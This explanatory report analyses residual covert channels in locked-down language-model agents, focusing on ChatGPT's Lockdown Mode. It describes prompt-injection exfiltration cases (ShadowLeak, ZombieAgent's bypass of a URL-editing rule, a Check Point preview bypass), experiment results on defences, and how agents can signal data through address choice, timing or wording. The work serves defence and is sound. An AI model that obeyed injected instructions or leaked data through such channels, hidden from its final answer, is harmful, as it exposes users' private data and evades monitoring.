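# Residual Covert Channels in Locked-Down Language Model Agents

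## Locked-down agents and covert channels: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a mail account. People give agents access to private messages and files, and have them work with web pages and documents that strangers wrote. A stranger whose text the model reads may be able to mislead it into sending out the private material, a transfer called exfiltration. Some vendors therefore offer locked-down agents, in which fixed rules disable or limit the riskiest tools. The model cannot override these rules. One example is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

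A locked-down agent still reads, answers, and uses whatever tools remain. If an outsider can observe some effect of that activity, the effect could in principle carry data. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to stop untrusted programs on shared computers from passing secrets to one another. They came to call the hidden paths covert channels. A covert channel that still works after a restriction is imposed is a residual channel.

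### How a document can turn an agent against its user

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened as one long sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. In prompt injection, a third party exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the model will read, and the model then follows them.

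Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which is data, so the database engine never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model has no such division to enforce, because it handles only tokens, the fragments of text that it predicts one after another. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he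 doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model.

Attacks can look like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email said that the reader's AI assistant was authorized to submit an employee's name and address to an outside service. When the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss such messages, because catching them is close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

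Models have become much harder to fool, and by autumn 2026 human testers were running out of successful attacks on some of them. But Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a capable enough automated attacker still gets through. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

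### Closing the exits

Even if some injections succeed, a designer can limit what they achieve. The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, describes the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. But an assistant that cannot see its user's mail or read outside documents is much less useful, so Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three to remove.

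A safeguard against prompt injection works best when it does not depend on the model's judgement. A rule that forbids live network requests applies whatever the model has just read, so it blocks requests prompted by a sophisticated injection as reliably as those prompted by a crude one. Engineers call such a safeguard deterministic. OpenAI concedes, in help text quoted by Willison, that hidden instructions may still reach the model in Lockdown Mode through a stored web page or an uploaded file, and may still distort its answer. The mode targets the final step of an attack, when data would leave the system.

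Some evidence suggests that controls outside the model hold up better than defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, a policy layer that checks an agent's actions from outside. On tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, 58% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. With Progent, a standard attack succeeded 10.8% of the time, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 4.2% of the time. By contrast, adapting attacks to defences inside the model has raised their success rate from almost zero to more than 90%. However, the adapted attack on Progent was a single handwritten one tested over three runs, and the paper treats the contrast as only suggestive.

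Strict rules also make an agent much less useful. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the edge of an agent's virtual machine, which all file operations and network requests must pass through. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks containing injected instructions, the monitor cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The monitor normally passes doubtful cases to a second language model. When the researchers had it refuse everything it could not approve from its written policy alone, security did not measurably improve, and the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with more than 80% for an agent with no defence. Vendors therefore have good reason to leave some features running.

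Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means that every effect the agent has on the outside world must pass through a monitor. Authorization means deciding which effects to allow. They can guarantee confinement even against a fully hostile agent, but only by assuming that there are no channels besides the ones they monitor. Their analysis excludes covert channels and any harm that the agent's written answer does on its own.

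### Lampson's confinement problem

That assumption has long been troublesome. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to someone else. The service needs the customer's confidential data to do its work, and the customer needs to be sure that it will not pass the data on to the service's owner. This is harder to check than whether the service computes correctly, because a leak generally leaves no evidence comparable to a wrong answer.

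Lampson then listed ways in which the service could leak data, from the obvious to the obscure. It could keep the data in its own memory until the owner next called it. It could write a file where the owner would find it, or send the owner a message. It could vary the bill for its work, since the owner has to receive a copy. If the operating system stops one program from opening a file while another has it open, the service could signal by opening and closing a file. And it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another program could detect as changes in the machine's speed.

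Lampson sorted these into three kinds: storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers now count storage channels as covert too, and treat Lampson's legitimate channels as cases of information hiding, in which two parties are allowed to communicate but hide extra information in their messages.

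Complete isolation would prevent leaks by forbidding a program to call any other program. Lampson thought this rule impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed confining every program that the service calls unless the customer trusts it, and letting the customer determine everything the service puts into the remaining channels. For example, the customer would calculate the bill in advance, and the operating system would hold the service to a prescribed pattern of activity, slowing it down or adding pointless disk traffic if necessary. Enforcing this could use a lot of computing resources. Lampson observed that limiting how much the covert channels can carry would use fewer, if the customer will accept some leakage.

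All of this assumes that someone has found the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* has recently come back into use for this reason. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) replaces the service with learned agents and starts from the same difficulty, that once a program has seen confidential data, controlling its official interfaces may not be enough to keep the data in.

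### The policy, the sender and the receiver

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), a standard for rating computer security that is better known as the Orange Book. It defines a covert channel as a communication channel that lets a process (a running program) transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. This definition depends on what the policy forbids rather than on what the designers intended, as Lampson's did, so the same path can be a covert channel on one system and an ordinary connection on another.

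Whether covert channels matter also depends on the kind of security policy. Under a discretionary policy, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and any program the owner runs can exercise the same right. A Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function, can therefore hand over the file through an ordinary request. Under a mandatory policy, the system sets the rules, typically by labelling data and users with levels such as "secret" and "unclassified", and neither users nor their programs can relax them. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), a handbook for vendors and evaluators, concludes that covert channels are irrelevant to discretionary policies, since a Trojan horse can leak the data without one.

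The hardware and software that enforce a system's policy make up its trusted computing base, or TCB, and must work correctly for the policy to hold. Everything else may be untrustworthy, as most application programs are on the systems the handbook covers. A covert channel runs through the TCB. The National Computer Security Center represents it as a variable inside the TCB and the operations that can alter or view that variable. An untrusted sender alters the variable and a receiver views it, although the policy forbids communication between them. They usually also need a way to synchronize, so that the receiver knows when a new value is ready.

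The handbook illustrates this with a directory on a Unix-like system that has a "low" and a "high" security level. A low process may not read anything high, but it may create what the handbook calls an upgraded directory, a high-level folder inside a low-level one. High processes can then put files into the folder or delete them. The low process cannot look inside, but it can try to remove the folder, which Unix allows only if the folder is empty. The result therefore reveals whether the folder contains a file. A high process can leak information by leaving a file in the folder or keeping it empty. Each attempt conveys one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the two processes can repeat it with new folders.

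The error message in this example leaks information even though no access check fails. It comes from a sensible convention that protects people from deleting files by accident. Multics, an earlier operating system, let users remove a folder with everything in it, so it did not have this channel. Unix could not easily adopt the same behaviour, because existing programs might depend on the refusal. Millen recalls a similar discovery at the research organisation MITRE. He had just proved mathematically that an experimental system obeyed the standard model of mandatory access rules when its designer explained that a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota.

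### Storage, timing and noise

The directory is a storage channel because one party changes a stored value and another observes it, here through an error message. In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and another measures it. Two programs that share a processor already have a timing channel, because the sender can use more or less of its turn while the receiver times its own wait. The National Computer Security Center saw no fundamental difference between the two kinds in theory and kept the distinction for consistency with the TCSEC. Millen mentions that specialists could not agree on how to classify a channel based on the movement of a disk arm.

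A channel's origin may matter more than its type to anyone trying to close it. Changing the rule about deletion removes the directory channel, but the processor channel appears on any system that lets programs at different levels share a processor, whatever rules its designers write. The handbook calls such channels fundamental.

A channel is noiseless if the receiver gets every bit right. The directory channel is noiseless because the two parties can use a private folder that no other user affects. The processor channel is noisy because other programs also take turns on the processor, which makes the delays harder to interpret. Noise slows a leak but doesn't stop it, because the sender can add redundancy that lets the receiver correct errors. This redundancy leaves fewer useful bits per second. Lampson had already pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through as long as the sender's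 effect on what the receiver observes is not zero. Researchers call the rate of a covert channel, in bits per second, its bandwidth, although in analogue engineering bandwidth is measured in hertz. The capacity of a channel is the highest error-free rate that any coding can achieve.

All these channels have a sender that cooperates in the leak. In a side channel, the victim leaks information unwittingly during its normal work, and an observer infers it from traces such as how long the work took. Language models have side channels too. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) lists attacks that recover information about prompts from response times and from caches that several users share, though these attacks typically require the attacker to run on the same hardware as the victim. A side channel reveals only what the victim's work happens to disclose, whereas a cooperating sender can choose the most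 valuable item and repeat it until it arrives.

### The same roles in an agent

In an agent, the user is Lampson's customer, and the model and any code it writes and runs are the service. The author of the injected text is the service's owner. The analogy is imperfect because Lampson's owner wrote the program, while an attacker only tries to influence a model that someone else trained, and may fail. Analysts usually don't count that chance of failure as protection. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent may be fully adversarial, which makes the misled model an untrusted sender in the traditional sense.

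Prompt injection also lowers one barrier to exploiting covert channels. In the classic attack, as Millen describes it, someone had to plant a Trojan horse, which then had to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a cooperating program without setting off an alarm in the audit records. With an agent, a paragraph in a document it reads may replace the Trojan horse, though the sender still needs a channel and a receiver.

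The TCB is the software around the model, including the sandbox (an isolated environment where code runs with limited access to networks and data) and the components that check tool calls and network requests. Hempel and colleagues include the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine in the TCB, and exclude the agent and its model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) draws a similar boundary. Its trusted parts are a compiler, a code library and the runtime that executes checked programs, and it treats the cloud-hosted model as a possible accomplice of the attacker. However, it allows a local language model on the trusted side to process classified content.

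In many agents, the model itself decides whether an action is safe. It is then enforcing the policy, which makes it part of the TCB by definition. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats this "probabilistic TCB" as an open research problem, since a TCB has to enforce its rules every time and a model behaves as intended only with some probability. Lockdown avoids the problem for exits that fixed rules close, but the problem remains wherever a connected app stays on and the model judges what to send through it.

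The lockdown rules serve as the mandatory policy. A user may be allowed to switch them off, but the model, which is the untrusted component, is not. An agent with open web access is closer to a discretionary system, because a misled model can send the data in an ordinary request without a covert channel. Residual channels are worth looking for only after the ordinary routes are closed.

The receiver can be anyone outside who can observe something that the model's behaviour changes. In an operating system, this was a file lock, a quota or a folder. The equivalents in an agent are less familiar, and designers do not expect to remove them all. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, prohibits raw data streams but acknowledges that signals could remain in the timing of requests, the length of outputs, whether a call happens at all, and the choice between equally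 acceptable wordings. It aims to reduce these to slow channels that an operator can monitor. Millen would call a signal in the choice of wording "information hiding", because the recipient is entitled to the text. Under the TCSEC definition, it is still a covert channel if the policy forbids that recipient from receiving the extra information.

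## What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off and what it keeps

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. It intended the mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said that most people would not need it. On 4 June it began offering the mode to personal accounts and self-serve ChatGPT Business accounts. The mode is optional and adds restrictions on top of ChatGPT's existing protections, such as sandboxing and monitoring.

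OpenAI publishes a list of the features the mode changes, so an outsider can work out much of what remains. The table is based on OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* as it stood in early December 2026.

| Feature | Status | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research (ChatGPT searches many sources and writes a report) | Disabled | Unavailable |
| Agent mode (ChatGPT browses websites and acts on them for the user) | Disabled | Unavailable |
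| Canvas networking (network access for code written in Canvas, an editing space beside the chat) | Disabled | Users cannot approve network access |
| File downloads | Disabled | ChatGPT cannot fetch files for data analysis |
| Web browsing | Limited | Cached pages only; results may be stale or missing |
| Images in answers | Limited | ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web |
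| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | Limited | No live access to outside services, and no write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Limited | Administrators choose which apps and actions remain |
| File uploads | Unchanged | ChatGPT can still analyse files that the user uploads |
| Image generation | Unchanged | Available wherever it normally is |
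| Memory | Unchanged | Separate settings apply |
| Sharing a conversation | Unchanged | Separate settings apply |
| Use of conversations to improve models | Unchanged | Separate settings apply |
| Network access in Codex (OpenAI's coding assistant) | Unchanged | Separate settings apply |

Most of these restrictions stop ChatGPT from contacting outside servers. A server receives the address that a visitor requests, so a misled model could leak data through its choice of address. OpenAI notes that these requests can happen in the background, for instance when software loads an embedded image or previews a link. The user may therefore not notice a leak, since the written answer can be free of sensitive data.

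The treatment of files shows that OpenAI chose which features to disable by whether they could send data out. Lockdown Mode blocks ChatGPT from downloading files but lets users upload them. Both kinds of file can contain the same hidden instructions and mislead the model, but only downloading requires ChatGPT to send a request to an outside server. The same reasoning probably explains why Lockdown Mode blocks web images but allows image generation, although OpenAI does not give its reason.

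When OpenAI announced the mode, it said that it disables a feature entirely if it cannot provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety. ChatGPT can still browse by reading stored copies of pages, which sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Agent mode has no obvious equivalent, because an agent that fills in forms and presses buttons on live websites has to contact those websites.

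OpenAI now describes the mode more cautiously than it did at first. In its February help text, reproduced in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), OpenAI said the mode worked by "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker. It now says the mode works by "limiting" these requests, wording that Willison quoted on 5 June. "Limiting" is more accurate because administrators of managed workspaces can leave apps with live network access switched on.

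### Why personal and managed accounts differ

Apps connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. They are harder to classify as safe or unsafe than the other features, because the same app may both contain the private data an attacker wants and provide a way to send it out.

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode automatically blocks live access to outside services, along with write actions (those that change something in the connected service) that conflict with its protections. It also removes features that depend on this access, including Finances in ChatGPT and shopping agents. In managed workspaces, the mode does not automatically disable every app, because some critical workflows rely on apps. OpenAI lets administrators decide which apps to allow, so protection depends partly on how well they configure the mode.

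The two kinds of account also differ in who can lift the restrictions. A personal user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, an owner creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns it to people or groups, following the rules in OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. Ordinary roles add permissions together, so a member can search the web if one role allows it, even if another turns it off. A Lockdown Mode role overrides ordinary roles, so its restrictions apply even if every other role grants the feature. To restore the feature, an owner has to remove the member from the Lockdown Mode role.

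The managed version is closer to a mandatory policy in the traditional sense, because the person using the agent cannot relax it. But neither version is stricter in every respect. A personal account has tighter default rules for apps, but its user can suspend those rules at any time. An employee in a managed workspace may be unable to suspend any rules and still have several live apps, if the administrator has allowed them.

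### Which app actions carry the most risk

OpenAI ranks app actions for administrators by their risk of exfiltration. The risk of a write action depends mainly on whether an attacker could see its effect. If a misled model adds a comment to a public document, the comment can carry private data to anyone who looks, whereas a comment on a document that only trusted colleagues can open reaches no outsider. Analysts of covert channels ask the same question about operating system variables.

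OpenAI rates two groups of actions as high risk and advises against enabling them. The first is all actions in untrusted apps, including read actions, which only retrieve information. OpenAI does not explain why reading is so risky here, but the likely reason is that the app's operator receives the live query and can see what the model asked for. The second is write actions in trusted apps when a broad or uncertain audience could see their effects. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable a write action unless they can confirm that a malicious actor cannot see its effect.

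Three kinds of access count as medium risk:

- Read actions in trusted apps create no visible effect, so they are less likely to carry data out. They can still give the model sensitive data that an attacker may try to extract by another route.
- Write actions in trusted apps with a limited audience are riskier than read actions. OpenAI recommends them only when the administrator is confident that trusted people alone will see the result.
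- Indexed sources that an administrator manages let ChatGPT retrieve material from an existing index, which avoids some live requests to the outside service. They can still expose sensitive information.

OpenAI's risk ranking has no low-risk category. It also has a weakness that follows from OpenAI's own reasoning. If reading a mailbox is dangerous mainly because the contents could leave by another route, the risk depends on which other actions are available. An administrator who approves actions one at a time could enable a read action in one app and a write action in another, each sensible on its own, without considering what the model could do with both.

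The ranking has changed since June, when OpenAI rated synced connectors as lower risk, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. OpenAI had already copied the data from these apps, so queries triggered no live network request. Personal accounts could use them in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI has since withdrawn app syncing for managed workspaces, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, and this probably explains the new wording. Users can now connect Google Drive for live access. Administrators who could once have offered employees a synced copy of their files may now have to choose between live access and none.

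For many apps, administrators can enable read and write actions separately and decide in advance whether ChatGPT may use actions the developer adds later. For apps without these controls, they can only allow or block the whole app. The difference matters because OpenAI's ranking applies to actions, and an app that is safe to read from may not be safe to write to.

A separate setting determines when ChatGPT must ask the user before it acts. The strictest option requires approval for everything, including reading. Another lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions automatically. If a model decides which actions are low-risk, that model is again part of the TCB. OpenAI says these settings do not override an administrator's limits on actions.

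Administrators can also reduce how much private data the model can reach. For supported apps, they can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, or exclude SharePoint files and Outlook messages with particular sensitivity labels. These labels work somewhat like the "secret" and "unclassified" markings on a trusted operating system, but less thoroughly. The Outlook setting does not inspect labels inside attachments, and the Google Drive controls cannot exclude individual files.

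### Codex and lists of trusted sites

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, which has to be restricted separately in Codex's own settings. There, users can turn internet access on or off, list the domains Codex may contact, and limit the types of web request it may send.

Codex therefore restricts network access differently. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's browsing sends no live requests to any website, whereas Codex with a list of permitted domains can still contact those domains live. For customers with regulated health data, OpenAI recommends configuring Codex to use only internal sources or specific trusted sites.

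A list of trusted sites keeps the agent more useful than stored pages do, but it gives weaker protection. Many legitimate websites support redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. OpenAI explains that a link can start on a trusted site and lead straight to an untrusted one, so a check of only the first address can miss the real destination. Stored pages avoid this problem because the browser does not contact the destination.

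OpenAI marks network access in Codex with an "Elevated Risk" label, which warns the user but doesn't block anything. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address a feature's risks. OpenAI offers such features outside its standard warranties, and may remove the label when it considers the risks reasonably mitigated.

### What OpenAI does not guarantee

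OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode should substantially reduce the risk of exfiltration through prompt injection but is not guaranteed to prevent it. It names three remaining sources of risk: enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and newly discovered techniques. Administrators can reduce the first by disabling apps. The second is harder to reduce because each feature may be safe by itself, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as OpenAI adds features.

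OpenAI has also changed how it describes the threat. In June, it said in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. OpenAI added that the impact could grow as attackers developed better methods. In its current answer, OpenAI no longer plays down the threat and calls prompt injection a known security risk whenever an AI system processes untrusted content.

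Willison thought the design looked very good when the mode reached personal accounts in June. He most valued its use of deterministic rules instead of an AI system's judgement. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against determined exfiltration attacks, since good protection requires a special mode. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, presented the mode as a worthwhile trade-off for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what data they handle. This is compatible with Willison's conclusion, since OpenAI may reasonably decide that most users would rather keep the features it disables.

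Willison was assessing the published design, and an implementation can fall short of it. Researchers at the security company Check Point later found a flaw in ChatGPT's web page previews that let them bypass Lockdown Mode. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported it on 5 November. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that AI security controls are only as strong as the application around them. The flaw is evidence against the claim that OpenAI had blocked every way for data to leave. It is weaker evidence against Willison's preference for fixed rules, because OpenAI could repair a faulty rule about windows and previews without making the model immune to deception.

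### How strong the evidence is for each retained feature

A feature that stays on in Lockdown Mode can leak data only if an outsider can observe something the model does through it. Researchers have demonstrated leaks through some of these features, while OpenAI has only warned about others and gives no warning about the rest.

The evidence is strongest against the page preview, because Check Point demonstrated that it could be used to bypass Lockdown Mode itself. OpenAI's help page doesn't list previews among either the restricted or the unchanged features, so an administrator who reviewed only the listed features would have missed them.

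Published flaws also affected other features that the mode leaves available, though this is weaker evidence about the mode:

- **Analysis of uploaded files.** In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a leak, since patched, from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code.
- **Conversation sharing.** In October, Parameter Labs described how a malicious shared conversation could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened it and clicked on a preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that this was a separate flaw in the same component as its own.
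- **Connected apps.** TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* covers a flaw that Check Point disclosed in September, in an internal service shared between the environments that run code for different accounts. It exposed data from connected apps, and OpenAI has closed the path.

Apps in general still carry the risk that OpenAI itself describes. A write action with a public effect can carry data out while working as its developers intended, so a patch cannot remove this risk without changing what the action does or who sees the result. Enabled apps may therefore matter more to users today than the flaws OpenAI has already fixed. Network access in Codex is also a continuing concern, since OpenAI labels it as risky and Lockdown Mode does not change it.

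OpenAI warns that cached pages and uploaded files may carry hidden instructions into ChatGPT, but it does not say that data can leave through either.

OpenAI does not warn of an exfiltration risk from memory, image generation or the use of conversations to improve models. This does not mean the features are safe, and they differ in how easily an outsider could observe them. Memory lets one conversation affect a later one, as a stored value does in a storage channel, but an attacker can detect the effect only by observing something about the later conversation. A generated image stays with the user unless they share it.

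## Web requests: cached pages, fixed links and name lookups

A web request can leak data even if the agent ignores the reply. By the time the reply arrives, the server has the requested address and has probably logged it.

The most obvious place to put data in a web request is the address, which can contain almost any text after the site's name. Many sites use this for ordinary purposes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. If ChatGPT has information that the user lives in London, it might offer a link to a car-search site with "London" in the address. Opening the link sends that location to the site. An attacker who misleads the model can get it to put more sensitive data in the same place. Encryption hides the full address from the networks in between, but the site still receives it.

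A request with a harmless address still reveals that someone made it. If a misled model opens a page only when some fact about the user is true, the page's owner can infer the fact from the visit, much as the low process in the Unix example could tell whether a folder was empty. The owner also knows when each request arrived, so a model that can influence the delay between requests has a timing channel.

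Opening a web page adds an entry to an outside party's server log, even though the agent's designers may think of it as a read action. In covert channel terms, this log is the variable that the model alters and the attacker views.

### One request, three designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an article. In the simplest design, a live fetch, the agent's software finds the server, connects to it and sends whatever address the model supplied. The site's owner can observe everything described above.

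In the second design, the software contacts the server only if the address is on an approved list. The model can no longer write its own text into the address, but the server's owner still sees which approved address the agent opened and when.

In the third design, the software looks for the page in a private cache of copies that the provider collected earlier. It returns the copy if there is one and nothing otherwise, so the request never reaches the site.

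| Design | What the site's owner can observe | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetch | The full address, the visit and its timing | None in usefulness |
| Approved addresses only | Which approved address the agent opened, and when | Other pages need the user's consent or stay closed |
| Private cache | Nothing about the conversation, if the provider fills the cache independently of it | Pages may be old or missing |

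The provider can observe the request in all three designs, because its own software handles it.

### Which defences stopped live requests in an experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how easily an agent with live web access leaks data. They built a test agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, placed made-up secrets in the text it was working from, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent automatically loaded the page's title, description and contents, one of which contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. The researchers ran that server, so they could count the requests that arrived instead of relying on the agent's answers.

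They tried 16 versions of the attack, 30 times each. The versions differed in where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. No requests reached it in another 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, so a filter that checked only the answer would have missed them.

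Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Requests reached the server in 99% of runs when the agent was told to send the secret whole and in 77% when it was told to send it in pieces, probably because the small model failed to follow the longer instructions. But splitting also made each request look less suspicious. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97% of runs with a whole secret and in only 26% of runs with a split one. This second comparison deserves less weight than the first, because the paper also reports a figure of 16% for the first three requests of a split attack taken together. Under the paper's own definition, that figure can't be lower than 26%, since the three requests include the first.

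Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one simple version of the attack, again with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
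| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious destinations | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The attack fooled the model every time, but the list of permitted domains blocked every resulting request because the software checked the destination after the model had made its decision. The researchers also combined the two defences that relied on persuading the model, and more than half of the attacks still got through.

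The three filters are harder to judge. The filter for suspicious destinations looked partly for tell-tale words in the address. The collection address in the paper's examples contains one of those words, so a more careful attacker might have got past it. With the filter for random-looking text, the model never tried to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. The paper suggests that the model avoids such text when the filter is active, but it is unclear how the filter could have changed the model's behaviour, since it checks an address only after the model has written it.

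The 88% figure comes from a test that Lan and colleagues deliberately made easy for the attacker, so it doesn't estimate the leak rate of current products. The secret was in plain view, the model had few standing instructions, and they tested only one small model. They argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but developers have since made leading models much harder to fool. The advantage of checking requests outside the model is more likely than the 88% figure to hold for current products.

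A list of permitted domains also has weaknesses that this experiment did not test. The attacker's domain was clearly off the list, but a real attacker might use a redirect on a permitted site or break into one. The researchers also considered asking the user to approve every request. They doubted this would work, because it removes much of the benefit of having an agent and users usually cannot tell whether a request described as a connection check is genuine.

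### ShadowLeak and the rule against editing addresses

In 2025, the security company Radware found a flaw, which it called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's deep research feature. The feature could open live web pages, and users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When deep research later read the inbox, it followed the instructions and sent private data from the mailbox to the attacker by opening a web address that contained it. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything.

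The model had access to both the mailbox and the open web, and nothing outside the model reliably stopped it from copying text from the mailbox into a web request. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the problem. Radware (2025) published its findings on 18 September.

Radware stressed that the data left from OpenAI's servers. An employer's firewall may record or block data that malicious software sends from an employee's laptop. But deep research runs in OpenAI's cloud, so the employer had no traffic to inspect, and only OpenAI was in a position to stop the request before it reached the attacker.

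According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. ChatGPT would refuse to add anything to an address, even if told to, so ShadowLeak could no longer make it write a user's data into a link.

Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, reported a way around the rule to OpenAI in September 2025, and Radware (2026) made it public on 8 January under the name ZombieAgent. The rule controlled what each address contained, but the model could still choose among addresses that the attacker had prepared. The attacker owned those addresses and could see which ones the model opened. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025 and that Radware did not explain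 how.

Lampson proposed that the customer should determine everything a confined program puts into its remaining channels. OpenAI's rule partly met this condition, because it fixed the content of every possible message but let the untrusted program choose which messages to send.

An agent that chooses among *N* addresses can convey at most log₂ *N* bits per request, which is one bit for two addresses and about ten bits for a thousand. Adding addresses therefore increases the capacity of each request only a little, while the total grows in proportion to the number of requests. This suggests that a designer who cannot remove the choice should pay particular attention to how many requests the agent can make.

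### Checking addresses against a public index

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a stricter protection, based on the idea that a web address that is already public, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data.

OpenAI finds such addresses with a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the pages it finds. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent can load the page. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT asks for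 confirmation before opening any link to those sites.

OpenAI preferred checking the exact address to using a list of reputable sites, partly because redirects can defeat such a list. It also expected a strict list to produce frequent false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. The address check lets an agent open an obscure public page without interrupting the user, and stops it from opening a newly invented address on a famous site.

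Besides ordinary browsing, the protection covers pages and bookmarks that an agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and searches and page visits in deep research. Applications that ChatGPT creates in Canvas run in a sandbox that checks for unexpected communications and prompts the user for consent to them.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". It leaves open what an attacker can learn from the agent's choice among addresses that all pass, a question ZombieAgent had raised. The security researcher Johann Rehberger discusses this question in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, published on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had reported leaks through web addresses to OpenAI in early 2023, and his article reviews the technical paper that accompanies OpenAI's post. He considers the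 index a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but not a complete fix, because the owner of a large website may already have many pages in the index and the agent still connects to them. He notes that OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its paper.

Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could store each page for a few minutes after the agent first opens it, or stop the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either would reduce the number of separate signals a site's owner receives, although some leakage would still be possible. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did something similar.

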